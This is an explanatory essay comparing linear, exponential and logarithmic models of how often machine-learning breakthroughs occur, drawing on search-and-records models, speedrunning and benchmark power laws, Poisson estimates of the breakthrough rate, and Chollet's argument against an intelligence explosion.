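# Discovery rates in machine learning: linear, exponential and logarithmic models of breakthrough progress

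## What the models relate: discoveries, their size, effort and time

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It advances partly because developers spend more on computing power and data, and partly because researchers find better methods, such as a new network design or a more stable way to train one. The discovery rate is how often researchers find such methods. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to make an assumption about this rate, even if they don't state it. In a linear model, the rate is constant. In an exponential model, each discovery makes later ones easier, so the rate grows. In a logarithmic model, researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the rate falls but never reaches zero.

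### The terms

A breakthrough is a discovery whose effect on a stated measure of performance exceeds a stated threshold. Without a shared measure and threshold, two careful people can disagree about how many breakthroughs occurred in the same decade. The essay *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) looked for "ground-breaking" work and found nothing comparable since March 2016, when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The essay also doubted that AlphaGo was all that exceptional. But Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. In *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cameron Berg (2022) listed transformers among a few candidate breakthroughs, along with deep learning and Q-learning, a method by which programs learn from rewards which action to take.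 The two assessments differ partly because of the threshold and partly because of hindsight. A discovery's effect can take years to show, so any count is probably too low for the most recent years.

Impact is how much one discovery changes the chosen measure. One possible unit, from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If scores on a test have risen by 2 points a year and a new method adds 10 points at once, the method's impact is five years. The result depends on how one extrapolates past progress, and AI Impacts admits to using judgment in doing so. If the scores had already been accelerating, the same 10 points would count for fewer years.

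The choice of measure matters just as much. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2024) gives the example of instruction fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. With it, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) outperformed an untuned model with 175 billion. By that comparison, the idea was worth more than a 100-fold increase in model size. The same idea would show little gain on a measure based on predicting ordinary web text.

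Research effort consists of the researchers, experiments and compute (processor time for those experiments) that a field uses to make discoveries. Headcount alone is a poor measure of it because better tools let each researcher do more. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) guessed that a researcher who codes twice as fast produces perhaps 1.5 times as much research, more or less depending on how often implementation is the bottleneck. Taken literally, the guess implies that implementation fills about two-thirds of a researcher's time. He also thought that the size and growth of the research community limit the supply of ideas, and later added that he had missed how that community grows as AI becomes popular. The number of discoveries per year therefore depends on both how hard the search is and how many people are searching. Counting discoveries per unit of effort separates these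 two factors, provided someone can measure the effort.

A paradigm is a shared approach, such as deep convolutional networks for images or transformers for text, within which researchers make many smaller discoveries. Berg reserves the phrase "major breakthrough" for insights that shift a paradigm. This threshold is so high that few discoveries meet it. Three historical examples have only two time intervals between them, which is too few to tell whether the pace is rising or falling.

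### Three curves that start out alike

The assumption about pace can matter more than anything else in a forecast. In *Question 5*, the instalment of his series on timelines, Berg asks the forecaster how many breakthroughs are still missing before artificial general intelligence (AGI), how long the next one will take, and whether each breakthrough speeds up the next, slows it down or makes no difference. His imaginary forecaster, Bob, expects two more breakthroughs, the first in under three years, and expects them to accelerate. Counting the last stretch to AGI, there are three waits, so Bob's total is less than nine years. Berg doesn't specify the rate of acceleration. If the first wait is three years and each later wait is half as long as the one before, the total is 5.25 years. If each wait is instead twice as long as the one before, the total is 21 years.

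Berg argues that none of the options is absurd, since familiar problems behave in each way. Sudoku gets quicker as the grid fills, chess gets harder after the opening, and scoring in football hardly depends on how long the match has run. He sees no fourth option. He is right about the average trend, but the average doesn't show when a field speeds up for a while and then slows down.

Now let N be the number of discoveries after t years, and let every model start at a pace of 2 a year:

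- linear: N = 2t
- exponential: N = 10(e^(0.2t) − 1)
- logarithmic: N = 10 ln(1 + 0.2t)

In the exponential model, the yearly pace is 2 + 0.2N, so each discovery raises it by 0.2 discoveries per year. In the logarithmic model, the pace is 2e^(−N/10), so each discovery lowers it by about 10%.

| Years | Linear | Exponential | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
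| 5 | 10 | 17 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 64 | 11 |
| 20 | 40 | 536 | 16 |

Discoveries are counted in whole numbers, and the curves barely differ in the early years. If discoveries arrive at random around their average pace, a count that averages 4 will often come out as 2 or 6, which hides the differences in the second row. After five years, an exponential field would usually be distinguishable from a linear one, but a logarithmic field still might not be. A forecaster who wants to know early which curve applies needs evidence other than the count.

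### Which axes?

"Progress is exponential" is ambiguous unless the speaker defines both axes. The vertical axis could be the number of discoveries or their total impact, and the horizontal axis could be calendar time or research effort.

In a hypothetical field, cumulative effort doubles every year, each unit of effort yields one discovery, and the nth discovery has an impact of 1/n. After five years the field has 32 discoveries with a total impact of about 4.1. After ten years it has 1,024 discoveries with a total impact of about 7.5, and after fifteen it has 32,768 with a total of about 11.

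| | Against calendar time | Against cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|
| Number of discoveries | exponential: doubles every year | linear: one per unit |
| Total impact | close to linear: about 0.7 a year | logarithmic: about 0.7 per doubling |

All of these descriptions are true at once, so two people could agree on every fact about the field and still disagree about whether it is advancing rapidly or stagnating.

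In *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, the computer scientist Victor Lagerkvist disputes the inference from "science advances exponentially" to "AGI is just around the corner". He grants that breakthroughs come in surges, but notes that many curves other than exponentials have surges too. He also argues that language models improve logarithmically, because a modestly better model requires vastly more training data. Both points seem right, but the second measures progress against data rather than time. If performance grows with the logarithm of the data and the data grow exponentially, performance grows linearly over time.

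One of his arguments fails because an exponential with a small enough growth constant barely rises with one extra text. He argues that improvement can't be exponential, since a single extra text would then make a model significantly better, which is absurd.

### Zeno's breakthrough

A reader's comment under *Question 5* best illustrates how the number of discoveries and their total impact can grow at different rates. The commenter called the example "Zeno's breakthrough", after the Greek philosopher whose runner covers half the remaining distance at each step and never arrives. The first discovery comes at time 1 and adds one unit of knowledge. The next comes 1/2 later and adds 1/2, the one after that comes 1/3 later and adds 1/4, and so on, with the impact halving each time and the wait shrinking slowly.

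| Discovery | Time of arrival | Impact | Total knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1/8 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 1/16 | 1.938 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1/32 | 1.969 |

The nth discovery arrives at time 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which for large n is close to ln n + 0.58. The number of discoveries by time t is therefore roughly 0.56e^t, so it grows about exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 with each unit of time. Total knowledge after n discoveries is 2 − 2^(1−n), which never exceeds 2. Knowledge gained per unit of time is the same for the first two discoveries and falls from then on.

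Berg replied that this was a "very interesting counterexample", but he suspected that it gets "increasingly sketchy" to call an eighth or a sixteenth of a unit a breakthrough in his sense. He accepted that a field can seem to be accelerating while its true breakthroughs are slowing down, and said this was something to watch out for.

The commenter thought that Berg had missed part of the point. If everyone counts a discovery of at least 1/16 of a unit as a breakthrough, there have been five by time 2.4, each after a shorter wait than the last, and the chart shows acceleration. A discovery of size 1/32 at time 2.45 is too small to count. Either the field suddenly seems to have hit a plateau, or somebody proposes lowering the threshold to 1/32 and draws a new chart that again shows acceleration. Each lowering of the threshold extends the exponential and hides the slowdown for one more step.

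Berg's strict definition does protect against this, but late. With the threshold fixed at 1/16, the warning comes only when the field already has 1.94 of its eventual 2 units. Classifying discoveries only as breakthroughs or not ignores their shrinking sizes, which would have given an earlier warning.

Halving is a steep decline that most people would notice. The commenter observed that the same problem arises more gradually if each discovery is 0.99 times as large as the last, and that it is then much easier to count the next discovery. The result is slightly worse than the comment suggests. Total knowledge has a limit of 100 units, but knowledge gained per unit of time rises until about the hundredth discovery, when the field already has 63 of those units. Until then, even someone who weighed every discovery correctly would see acceleration, so adding up impacts is better than counting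 discoveries but doesn't reveal a distant limit either.

The commenter believed that this pattern of more frequent but smaller discoveries is fairly common in research, but gave no data. The example shows that the number of discoveries can accelerate while progress dwindles toward zero, but not how often this happens.

### How the scale changes the shape

Even for total impact, the shape of the curve depends on the units chosen. For example, if a model's error rate on a test halves every two years, its gains in accuracy shrink over time, but the logarithm of its error rate falls linearly.

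| Year | Error | Accuracy | Elo-style rating | Questions per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 68% | 131 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | 288 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 8% | 92% | 424 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 4% | 96% | 552 | 25 |
| 8 | 2% | 98% | 676 | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 798 | 100 |

Measured by accuracy, the gains shrink from 16 points to 1, and the field looks nearly finished. The logarithm of the error falls in a straight line. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If each question is treated as a game that the model wins or loses, the model's rating also follows an almost straight line. The number of questions per error grows exponentially, doubling every two years. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, also depends on a choice of scale.

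Which column to prefer depends on what the model is for. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues for looking beyond accuracy when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is p^n. That chance drops to one half at a length of ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The last tenfold increase takes less than one percentage point of accuracy. Each further doubling of the length takes a smaller gain in accuracy per step, so the same progress can appear as diminishing returns in one column and exponential growth in another. The derivation assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that a model never corrects its mistakes. The paper's experiments found that language models do not keep a constant accuracy over long tasks, and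 the paper acknowledges that they may correct themselves, so the formula is a guide to how length grows with accuracy and not to the actual lengths.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a related argument about the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo argues that humans have a limited number of skills that AI systems lack. He presumes that few of these matter for a very long task without already mattering for a somewhat shorter one. If that is so and systems pick up the missing skills at a constant rate, the horizon will grow faster than exponentially.

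An efficiency factor measures the reduction in resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* cites OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, by a factor of 44, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Such factors multiply, so, as Irpan notes, ten separate improvements of 1.26 times each produce the same tenfold gain as one paradigm shift. If the threshold for a breakthrough is a factor of 2, the paradigm shift counts as a breakthrough but none of the ten smaller improvements does, even though the total gain is the same. Because the factors multiply, a steady rate of equal-sized improvements, which gives a linear count, is enough to make efficiency grow exponentially.

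### Returns to compute and returns to research

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort yields less progress than the one before. In machine learning, people use the phrase for two relationships and often take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

A scaling law is a measured relationship in which a model's error falls as a power of the compute, data or parameters that go into it. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates from a well-known set of scaling charts that halving the test loss (the prediction error on unseen text) from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by roughly 11%. Ord calls these extreme diminishing returns and says the charts conceal them, because the axes are scaled so that the line runs from corner to corner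 whatever the numbers are. He repeats the warning in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* for charts that put inference compute, which a model uses while answering, on a logarithmic horizontal axis. His arithmetic is sound but covers only loss. As with accuracy per step, a small drop in loss could bring a large gain in what a model can do.

Returns to research measure how much methods improve for each further unit of effort spent improving them. If one laboratory keeps its methods and buys ten times the compute, and its loss falls by 11%, a second laboratory that keeps its compute and finds methods ten times as efficient will get the same reduction. The scaling law describes what either laboratory gains from its factor of ten, but not how many researcher-years the second laboratory needed, or whether its next factor of ten will take as many again or a hundred times more. Returns to compute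 can therefore be very poor while research keeps improving methods at a constant rate, and the reverse is also possible.

The contributions of compute and ideas are hard to separate in practice, partly because compute for experiments is itself part of research effort. Irpan estimated in 2015 that compute accounted for 50% of AI progress, then raised his estimate to 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024, attributing the rest to better algorithms or ideas. He called the original split a "horrid simplification", because new ideas make better use of hardware and more hardware lets researchers try more ideas.

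The two also compete for money. Irpan believed that better general algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by reward) had yet to be found, but that the search was hard to justify when the same compute could go into more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A lack of discoveries in one area may therefore mean that nobody was looking there, and we can't tell that apart from a shortage of ideas by counting discoveries per year.

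## Logarithmic progress: why each further breakthrough takes more search

A simple logarithmic model treats research as repeated search. Researchers try one method after another, each attempt has a random quality, and the field keeps the best one so far. An attempt that beats all earlier ones is a record. Suppose the attempts are independent, come from one unchanging pool of possible methods and never tie. Then each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the nth attempt sets a record is 1/n.

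The expected number of records is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58. This gives 2.9 records after 10 attempts, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000, so every tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3. The same sum gave the arrival times in Zeno's breakthrough, where the number of discoveries grew exponentially. Here it gives the number of discoveries, which therefore grows logarithmically. The result is the same whether good methods are common or rare, because it depends only on how the attempts rank.

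The waits between records are long and very uneven. After n attempts, the chance that none of the next m sets a record is n/(n + m). After 1,000 attempts, a field has an even chance of no new record in the next 1,000, and a one-in-ten chance of none in the next 9,000. A long wait therefore does not indicate that the pool is empty. The number of records also varies, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 after 1,000 attempts, so two fields with the same pool and the same effort could easily have 5 records and 10.

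Most fields work on more than one problem. If a field divides its attempts among ten problems, its total number of records is the sum of ten logarithms, and each record lowers the overall pace by only about a tenth. The earlier formula N = 10 ln(1 + 0.2t) describes this mild slowdown.

### How much each record adds

A record is a breakthrough only if it is large enough, and its size depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast exceptional qualities become rare. The economist Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a rule that covers nearly every case. Let F(x) be the chance that a single attempt exceeds quality x, and let Z be the best of K attempts. As K grows, the product K·F(Z) settles into a fixed distribution with a mean of 1. The best result so far therefore sits near the level that one attempt in K exceeds, and solving F(Z) = 1/K gives its approximate size:

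- exponential tail, F(x) = e^(−x): Z ≈ ln K
- Pareto tail, F(x) = x^(−β): Z ≈ K^(1/β)
- quality spread evenly between 0 and 1: Z ≈ 1 − 1/K

A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so very large values are rare but not negligible. A smaller β makes the tail heavier. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thinner tail than the exponential.

| Attempts | Expected records | Best, Pareto (β = 2) | Best, exponential | Best, normal | Best, bounded |
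|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 32 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 0.999999 |

All four fields set records equally often. With the exponential tail, a new record exceeds the old one by one unit on average, however high the old one was, so total progress is also logarithmic. With the Pareto tail, a new record is on average twice the old one. In the bounded case, a new record closes half of the remaining gap on average. This is the same halving as in Zeno's breakthrough, except that the waits between records lengthen instead of shrinking.

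The share of records that count as breakthroughs depends on both the threshold and the tail. If the threshold is a gain of one unit, the share stays at about 37% in the exponential field. In the bounded field, as in Zeno's breakthrough, the gains eventually become too small to meet any fixed threshold. A thousand attempts yield only seven or eight records, too few to estimate the shape of the tail easily.

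### Kortum's constant flow of patents

Economists have used this model to explain why much more research has not brought much faster growth. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) reports that research employment in the United States rose sixfold over about four decades, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In Kortum's model, researchers draw production techniques at random, and producers of each good use the best technique found so far. A draw that beats it yields a patent. Each patent is therefore a record, and records get harder to set as the best technique improves.

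The number of records grows with the logarithm of total draws, so records arrive at a constant rate when total draws grow exponentially. A sixfold rise over forty years is about 4.5% a year. If total draws grow at that rate, a typical good gets a new record every 22 years or so, no matter how large the research workforce becomes.

Constant patenting doesn't guarantee constant productivity growth, because growth depends on the size of the improvements. With a Pareto tail, each record is a percentage improvement, and productivity grows at the growth rate of the draws divided by β. If the draws grew by 4.5% a year and β were 2, productivity would grow by about 2.2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same draws would add a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Kortum's result therefore depends on the heavy tail. His earlier working paper, *A Model of Research,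 Patenting, and Technological Change*, explains that firms keep paying for the search because a patent on a percentage improvement is worth more in a larger economy.

### Jones's recipes

Jones is uneasy about assuming a Pareto tail, and asks whether ordinary thin tails could also produce exponential growth. In his model, researchers combine ideas. With N ingredients, each of which a recipe either includes or leaves out, there are 2^N possible recipes. Most are worthless, but even with a thin tail, the quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. So if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the quality of the best recipe does too.

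Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and adds about 0.7 new records on average, whether it is the tenth ingredient or the thousandth. The number of records still grows logarithmically with the number of attempts, but attempts now grow exponentially, so progress no longer slows.

How fast quality grows still depends on the tail of the distribution. If N grows at 4% a year, the best recipe improves by 4% a year with an exponential tail and 2% with a normal one. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has a tail so thin that even this many attempts give only linear growth. If the logarithm of quality is normally distributed, growth is faster than exponential.

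Kortum's and Jones's economic models differ in a testable way. In Kortum's model, large valuable ideas arrive at a constant rate, whereas in Jones's, small ones arrive at an exponentially growing rate. Jones reports that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours his model. But Kortum was explaining a period of flat patenting, so the comparison depends on the years chosen. This evidence is also suggestive at best, because patent counts respond to changes in patent law and publication counts respond to academic incentives.

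For machine learning, Jones's more doubtful assumption is that when researchers add an ingredient, they learn the quality of every recipe that contains it. With 300 ingredients there are about 2 × 10^90 recipes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The assumption is reasonable to the extent that theory or experience can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. But if each promising combination of network design, data and training method needs its own training run, the number of attempts grows only as fast as the number of runs. Progress is then linear if the number of runs grows exponentially and the distribution of recipe quality has an exponential tail.

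### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached a similar law from the history of science. According to Owen Cotton-Barratt's post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher started in *Scientific Progress* (1978) from the observation that "first rate" discoveries accumulate linearly over time while resources grow exponentially, and inferred that discoveries grow with the logarithm of resources. Rescher also proposed a mechanism based on the limits of scientific instruments, which Cotton-Barratt thinks applies only in fairly restricted domains.

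The inference depends on an accurate count of first-rate discoveries. If historians tend to pick a similar number of highlights from every decade, the cumulative count grows linearly regardless of the actual rate of discovery. With exponentially growing budgets, the count is then logarithmic in spending. Counting discoveries that pass a fixed threshold on a stated measure would avoid this, but few sciences have a measure that covers a century.

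Rescher also stated the law more generally, holding that knowledge is the logarithm of the available information, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that each additional parameter multiplies the information but adds only one step of knowledge. Knowledge is thus related to information as ingredients are to recipes. Rescher concludes that knowledge lags far behind information, whereas Jones concludes that a few new ingredients open up a vast number of recipes.

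Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns from theory before he knew of Rescher's work. He considers a field with many dissimilar problems, whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude. In a simple version, ten problems take between 1 and 10 units of effort, ten take between 10 and 100, ten take between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Researchers who start with the easiest solve ten more with each tenfold increase in total effort, so the number of solutions grows with the logarithm of effort. This result doesn't depend on luck or blind sampling.

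Cotton-Barratt's examples include new drug approvals in the United States, which rose roughly linearly while spending rose exponentially, though he grants that running out of easy targets may not fully explain this. Another example is the experience curve, in which the cost of a good tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time its total production doubles. This is what we would expect if the number of improvements grows logarithmically with production and each improvement cuts costs by a similar factor. If production grows exponentially, the cost then falls exponentially over time, and Cotton-Barratt suggests that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, works this way. Slow drug discovery and fast chip progress could therefore have the same underlying rate of discovery and differ only in how the discoveries combine.

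*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total workforce. The law held in both fields except in their early phases, when a square-root law fitted better. If a field grows from 100 researchers to 10,000, its output grows tenfold under a square-root law but only doubles under a logarithmic one. Cotton-Barratt's theory also allows for higher returns at the start of a field and lower returns near its end.

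Even in the mature phases, the ratio of returns to investment fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler attributes to cycles in scientific progress. He also found constant or increasing returns in mathematics when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms. The number of first-rate results grew more slowly than the workforce, while routine results grew at least as fast, so whether returns diminished depended on how important a result had to be to count.

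### Records in speedrunning and machine learning

Speedrunning, the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible, has far longer series of records than machine learning. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,731 world records from 25 categories, each with at least 50 records. They found that the size of an improvement follows a power law in its position in the series. If R_n is the nth record time, the relative improvement log(R_n / R_(n+1)) is roughly A·n^β, with random error. Over the first 50 records, β averaged −0.93, so the tenth improvement was about an eighth as large as the first. The trend was useful for forecasting because the spread around it stayed about the same throughout the series.

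To test it, they fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the sizes of the remaining 1,481 improvements. The average absolute error was 0.59%, against 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement. On a measure that gives more weight to large misses, the error fell less, from 3.33% to 3.20%, but the difference was still statistically significant. The model wasn't clearly better than a moving average of past improvements, with the average's decay rate tuned in hindsight. When they combined the power law with a simple model of when records occur, and predicted world records eight weeks ahead, the error fell from 3.99% to 3.17%.

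Blind search from a fixed pool predicts the timing of records poorly. At a constant rate of attempts, each wait between records should be about e, or 2.7, times as long as the last. Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits in both speedrunning and machine learning were constant or grew slowly. Effort has probably grown, which would shorten the waits, but not by enough to explain the speedrun records. By the formula ln n + 0.58, 50 records would take about 3 × 10^21 blind attempts, more than any community of players has made.

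Players practise, copy the record holder's route and try to improve on it. If every attempt starts from the current best and has a fixed 5% chance of improving it, 1,000 attempts give 50 records on average, compared with 7.5 for blind search. Researchers build on published methods in the same way, and the pool of ideas can change when faster hardware makes an old one practical. Jones accounts for some of this within a fixed pool, since new ideas become ingredients for later ones, as the telephone and the semiconductor did for the smartphone.

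If speedrun records arrive at a roughly constant pace and the nth improvement is proportional to 1/n, total progress still grows about logarithmically with time. Progress slows here because the improvements get smaller, whereas in the search model with an exponential tail it slows because records become rarer while the size of each improvement stays the same.

Erdil and Sevilla also criticise defending the blind search model by assuming that the number of combinations grows. Anyone free to choose both the tail of the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records, so a good fit explains little. This criticism is fair when the number of attempts is unknown, but it would be much weaker if someone counted them, for example from a laboratory's training logs.

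For machine learning, they used 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks from the website Papers with Code, up to November 2021. They converted error rates to log-odds, the scale behind the Elo-style ratings above, and fitted the same kind of power law. The exponent was −0.57, so the tenth improvement was about a quarter as large as the first, a much gentler decline than in speedrunning. They also held back the final improvement on 254 benchmarks and predicted it.

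| Forecast of the final improvement | Average absolute error | Error with more weight on large misses |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Sizes decline exponentially | 10.8% | 17.3% |
| Sizes decline by a power law | 10.6% | 16.9% |

Both declining models clearly beat the forecast of no improvement, but their results are too close to choose between them. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* reports no definitive evidence of a power law in the benchmarks. The choice of model affects the long-run forecast. If each improvement is a fixed fraction of the one before, as in Zeno's breakthrough, total improvement has a limit. Under a power law, the total has a limit only if the exponent is below −1. With an exponent of −0.57, it keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of improvements.

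Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were far from their lowest achievable error, but expected the trend to change closer to that limit. Their data end in 2021, before many later benchmarks saturated. About 2% of individual improvements differed from the fitted size by a factor of seven or more, so a sudden large jump could occur even while returns steadily diminished.

It is still unknown why the sizes follow a power law. One explanation the researchers considered is that a newly popular game attracts far more effort than its difficulty requires, and that the power law lasts until this surplus runs out. A standard equation with that property fitted the speedrunning data poorly, and the researchers doubt the explanation.

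### The cost of finding something new

AI systems that generate and check candidate proofs or molecules come closer to sampling from a pool than human researchers do. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a loop in which a system generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the system retrains on the accepted ones. It counts distinct valid discoveries rather than records, so a new result only has to differ from earlier ones, not beat them. The obstacle is repetition, since a system that samples at random keeps finding results it already has.

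They assume a Zipf tail, in which the jth most likely discovery turns up with probability proportional to j^(−α), with α greater than 1. After S valid samples, the system has probably found the discoveries expected to appear at least once, which are roughly the first S^(1/α). The number of samples needed for D discoveries is therefore proportional to D^α. Ten times as many discoveries take 100 times as many samples if α is 2, and about 16 times as many if α is 1.2. This is a power law, so returns diminish less severely than under a logarithm. If compute doubles every year, discoveries double every α years.

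The law holds only if a steady share of the samples is valid, the verifier keeps accepting a steady share of those, and the domain is far from exhausted. The exponent is an input to the theorem, so its values for particular domains are illustrative and not measurements. Avestimehr and colleagues also acknowledge that treating discoveries as separate items leaves out conceptual reframing and new kinds of measurement.

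Learning from earlier discoveries doesn't always help in this model. If the system retrains on its own accepted results without being anchored to a fixed base distribution, it favours those results more with every round, and may never find some valid results that it could have produced at the start. Anchoring prevents this, but can't introduce anything that the base distribution excludes. Human experts can introduce such results by steering the search towards ideas that the system would practically never generate.

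Checking candidates also gets harder as new valid results become rarer. Suppose that half of 1,000 candidates are invalid and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of those, which lets in 5 errors. If it also accepts 10 new valid results, a third of the additions are wrong. If a later batch of 1,000 lets in the same 5 errors but contains only 1 new valid result, five-sixths of the additions are wrong. The verifier therefore has to become more accurate to keep the collection as reliable as before.

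Mathematics would be a natural place for the slowdown to appear. Suppose AI systems become far better than people at every mathematical task and then stay at that level. They would quickly settle many open conjectures, but not all of them, because the space to search is too large. For the same reason, they wouldn't immediately prove that chess is a draw. Once they had used a lot of compute on the remaining problems, a small percentage increase in compute would probably add only a small chance of solving any one of them. Results would come quickly at first and then become rare, even if total compute kept rising.

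In the very long run, resources can grow no faster than the cube of time, because that is how fast the volume a civilisation can reach grows in three-dimensional space. At that rate, compute doubles three times between year 100 and year 200, and the next three doublings take until year 400. If each doubling allows about the same number of old conjectures to be solved, the total number solved grows with the logarithm of time.

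How steeply the discovery rate declines depends on how the chance of success responds to extra compute. The decline would be gentler for systems that make better use of additional thinking time than people do. These systems could also pose new problems endlessly, so the rate of new theorems needn't fall. But they would solve the most interesting problems first, and later theorems would increasingly resemble arbitrary puzzles.

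## Linear progress: a steady pace bought with growing effort

A field can make breakthroughs at a steady pace for either of two reasons. It may have an inexhaustible supply of discoveries and put in a constant amount of effort. Or each breakthrough may take more effort than the last, while total effort grows fast enough to compensate. The past record can look the same in both cases, but in the second, the pace will slow once effort stops growing.

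### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

The simplest model of a steady pace is the Poisson process, in which breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ per year. The number in t years averages λt, the wait between breakthroughs averages 1/λ years, and the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). The process is memoryless, so even after ten years without a breakthrough, the expected wait for the next one is still 1/λ years.

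A short record leaves λ very uncertain. Suppose someone counts three deep learning breakthroughs in the 14 years since 2012: AlexNet, the transformer in 2017, and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, in 2024. The best estimate of λ is 3/14, or 0.21 a year. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more breakthroughs in 14 years, and the upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer.

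| | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of at least one in 5 years | Expected number in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.044 | 23 years | 20% | 0.9 |
| Best estimate | 0.21 | 4.7 years | 66% | 4.3 |
| Upper end | 0.63 | 1.6 years | 96% | 12.5 |

Even these estimates are probably too high, since 2012 was chosen as the starting year because AlexNet appeared then. Without AlexNet, there are two breakthroughs in 14 years, which fit any rate from 0.017 to 0.52 per year.

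At a constant rate, all three breakthroughs would fall in the last seven of the 14 years one time in eight, though many people would see acceleration in that pattern. The relative error of the estimated rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of breakthroughs, so reducing it to 20% takes 25 breakthroughs, or 117 years at 0.21 a year. A lower threshold would supply more events, but their sizes could then shrink unnoticed, as in Zeno's breakthrough.

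### Exponential effort and logarithmic returns

If total impact is the logarithm of cumulative effort, as in several of the search models, and cumulative effort grows as e^(gt), then total impact is ln(e^(gt)) = gt. This is a straight line for any constant growth rate g, which sets the slope. Each further unit of impact multiplies cumulative effort by e, or about 2.7, so it takes about 1.7 times as much effort as all previous work in the field combined.

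In this model, if total attempts in a blind search grow exponentially at rate g, records arrive almost exactly as a Poisson process with λ = g. Three records in 14 years is about what a single problem would yield if attempts grew by 24% a year. We therefore could not tell from the dates alone whether the field has an inexhaustible supply of discoveries or a rapidly growing workforce.

The two cases differ once yearly effort levels off and cumulative effort grows by a constant amount each year. With an inexhaustible supply, breakthroughs continue at 0.21 a year. If returns are logarithmic, the pace falls to g/(1 + gτ) after τ years, which means it halves in less than five years and drops to a quarter after 14. A forecaster therefore needs to know how effort has grown and how long it can keep growing.

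### Chollet's argument

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) used the second model to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves its own design and each improvement brings the next one sooner. His argument has four steps.

Resources for science, including computing power, have grown exponentially. Chollet draws on historical estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, and grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Each discovery also makes research easier, since later researchers understand more and have better tools. Both facts should make progress accelerate, yet the impact of science has grown roughly linearly. Chollet judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and perhaps slightly less. He concludes that discoveries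 must be getting exponentially harder, at a rate that cancels out the gains from growing resources and from earlier discoveries.

The third step is the weakest. Chollet rightly sets aside counts of papers and patents, which mostly reflect the number of people employed, but he replaces them with a general impression. He later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplies the data. But even expert ratings have no natural unit, and a physicist who calls two discoveries equally important may already be using a logarithmic scale.

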